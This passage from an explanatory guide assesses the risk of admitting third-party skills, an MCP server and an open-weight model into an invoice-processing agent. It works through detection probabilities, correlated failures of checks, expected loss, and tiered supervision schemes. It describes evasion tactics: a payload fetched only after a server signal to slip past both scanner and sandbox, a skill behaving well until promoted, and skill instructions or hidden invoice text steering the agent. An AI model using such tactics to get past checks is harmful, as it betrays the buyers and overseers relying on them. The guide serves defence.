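| Pass the scan and sandbox, adaptive suppliers | 630 | 82,467 | 0.76% |
| Also pass the engineer's review | 63 | about 78,344 | 0.08% |

Against adaptive suppliers, the two automated checks lower the chance that a skill is malicious only from 1% to 0.76%, and they reject about one harmless skill in six. The engineer's review then cuts the remaining chance to about a tenth of its value. If the engineer only ran a public scanner and approved its result, the 10% figure would be far too optimistic.

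The result also depends on the starting figure. If 12% of comparable skills were malicious, the chance that this one is malicious would be about 9.3% after the two automated checks and still 1.1% after the review.

A small risk from each skill can also add up to a substantial risk across many. A company that uses 50 skills, each with a 0.76% chance of being malicious, has about a 32% chance that at least one is. If the chance for each skill is 0.08%, the overall chance falls to about 4%.

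### When two checks miss the same skills

Multiplying the rates assumes that the checks fail independently, so that the sandbox is as likely to catch a malicious skill that passed the scan as one that failed it. Often it is less likely to, because one trick can defeat both checks. For example, a script that downloads its harmful part only after a signal from the publisher's server may contain nothing the scanner recognises and do nothing harmful in the sandbox.

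Of the same 1,000 malicious skills, from publishers who have not practised, 200 pass the scan and 130 pass the sandbox. If the two checks fail independently, 26 skills pass both. If every skill that passes the sandbox also passes the scan, the scan catches nothing that the sandbox misses, and 130 pass both. The share of malicious skills among those admitted is then 0.16%, five times the earlier estimate.

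If suppliers adapt and the engineer reviews the skills, in the worst case all 100 malicious skills that would fool the engineer also pass both automated checks. The final chance is then about 0.13% instead of 0.08%.

Bhardwaj's experiment shows such overlap. His tool's pattern rules caught 250 of 270 malicious skills. A second rule, which looks for signs that sensitive data could flow to untrusted addresses, fired 44 times, but only on skills the patterns had already caught. If each alert came from a different skill and the two methods were independent, the second rule should have caught about three of the 20 skills the patterns missed.

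Bhardwaj says he can't tell whether the method or his set of test skills is responsible for this result. Even so, his tool treats agreement between the two methods as independent confirmation and raises the finding's severity, which the result doesn't justify.

For the second step of the calculation, the company needs the sandbox's pass rate among malicious skills that have already passed the scan. A marketplace could measure this by planting malicious skills, but a single buyer usually can't. Two scanners that use the same language model probably miss many of the same malicious skills, so a cautious buyer should count two similar checks as one and add checks that are likely to fail for different reasons.

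### Limiting the harm instead

The company can also reduce the loss a malicious skill could cause. The expected loss is the chance that the skill is malicious multiplied by the loss it would cause. If stolen bank details could cost the company $500,000 and the chance of malice is 0.76%, the expected loss is $3,800.

The invoice skill needs no network connection to extract totals from a PDF. Suppose removing network access cuts the possible loss to $5,000, mostly from time spent correcting false totals. The expected loss then falls to $38, even though the company has learned nothing more about the publisher.

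| Evidence | Expected loss with network access | Expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and sandbox run (0.76%) | $3,800 | $38 |
| Scan, sandbox run and engineer's review (0.08%) | about $400 | about $4 |

The company should choose its restrictions before deciding how much evidence to pay for, because the engineer's review lowers the expected loss by about $3,400 if the skill has network access but by only $34 if it doesn't. The engineer should probably read the forty lines anyway, to check that $5,000 is a realistic limit.

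A restriction also makes the decision less dependent on guesses about the supplier. Even if the chance of malice were 20%, the expected loss without network access would be $1,000. Expected loss can understate the severity of a loss that the company could not survive, which is another reason to limit the largest possible loss.

The restriction has to apply to the agent as well as the script. If the script runs without a network connection but the agent can still send email, the agent could follow an instruction in the skill to send the data. While the agent processes invoices, it should be able to reach only the services it needs. The company has to enforce this outside the model, in the software that runs the agent.

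Two research proposals grade skills by how much access they receive. Jiang and colleagues suggest four tiers:

1. The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
2. The agent can read the instructions.
3. The skill can act, but only in a sandbox or with a person's approval for each action.
4. The skill can act without approval for each action, within set limits.

They warn that the second tier protects the buyer only if the system blocks the agent's tools while the agent reads, because instructions alone can lead it to act.

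*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) grades how closely people supervise each skill. At the lowest level, the agent only drafts actions. At the second, a person approves each draft before the agent carries it out. At the third, a person spot-checks completed actions, and at the top level the agent acts freely and people audit it afterwards. Only a person can raise a skill's level, but a simple program can lower it after a serious failure. Software outside the model checks the level before any external action. Sensitive actions, such as refunds above a set amount, need approval at every level. The invoice agent already works at the second level for payments, because a clerk releases each one.

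Jiang and colleagues would promote a skill to the top tier after it has behaved reliably many times. A malicious supplier can therefore make a skill behave well until it is promoted. Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how a skill's results should affect its level, and they have not tested their design. A company that adopts either scheme should require new evidence before each promotion, such as a code review, and keep the strictest limits on actions it can't reverse.

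### Decisions for the three components

The company can't cut off the start-up's server as it can the invoice script, because the server has to receive requests about the ledger to be useful. The decisions below apply if the engineer found nothing suspicious in the skill, the start-up signed the proposed warranty, neither trial account could read the other's ledger, and the model made one wrong payment in the planned 4,750 tests.

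| Component | Decision | Main reason | When to refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice skill, version 1.4 | Restrict: run the approved files without network access | The publisher is anonymous and may have practised on public checks, and the skill doesn't need a connection | The engineer can't follow the script, or it won't work offline |
| Start-up's MCP server, release 3.2 | Restrict: allow it to read only the records the agent needs, and review the approval every three months | The start-up can change the server at any time, and its SOC 2 report says little about keeping customers' records apart | The start-up withdraws the warranty, or one trial account can read another's ledger |
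| Open-weight model | Admit: let it enter payments for a clerk to release | It met the claimed limit in the company's own tests, and the payment tool rejects accounts outside the vendor register | Anyone proposes to let it release payments without the clerk |

The decision on the server is the least certain of the three. The agent may be able to compare invoices with purchase orders without a live connection to the ledger. If a nightly export of purchase orders would be enough, the company should refuse the server and avoid the risk altogether.

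The model's errors should be rare enough for the clerk to handle. If the company received 100 invoices a year with hidden instructions, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one wrong entry every ten years on average. An attacker who found an instruction that worked more often could cause more wrong entries, but the register would still block payments to the attacker's own account.

The company tested the model with only the payment-entry tool connected, but the working agent will also have the skill and the server. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the company should repeat the hidden-text invoice test on the assembled agent before the clerk releases a real payment.
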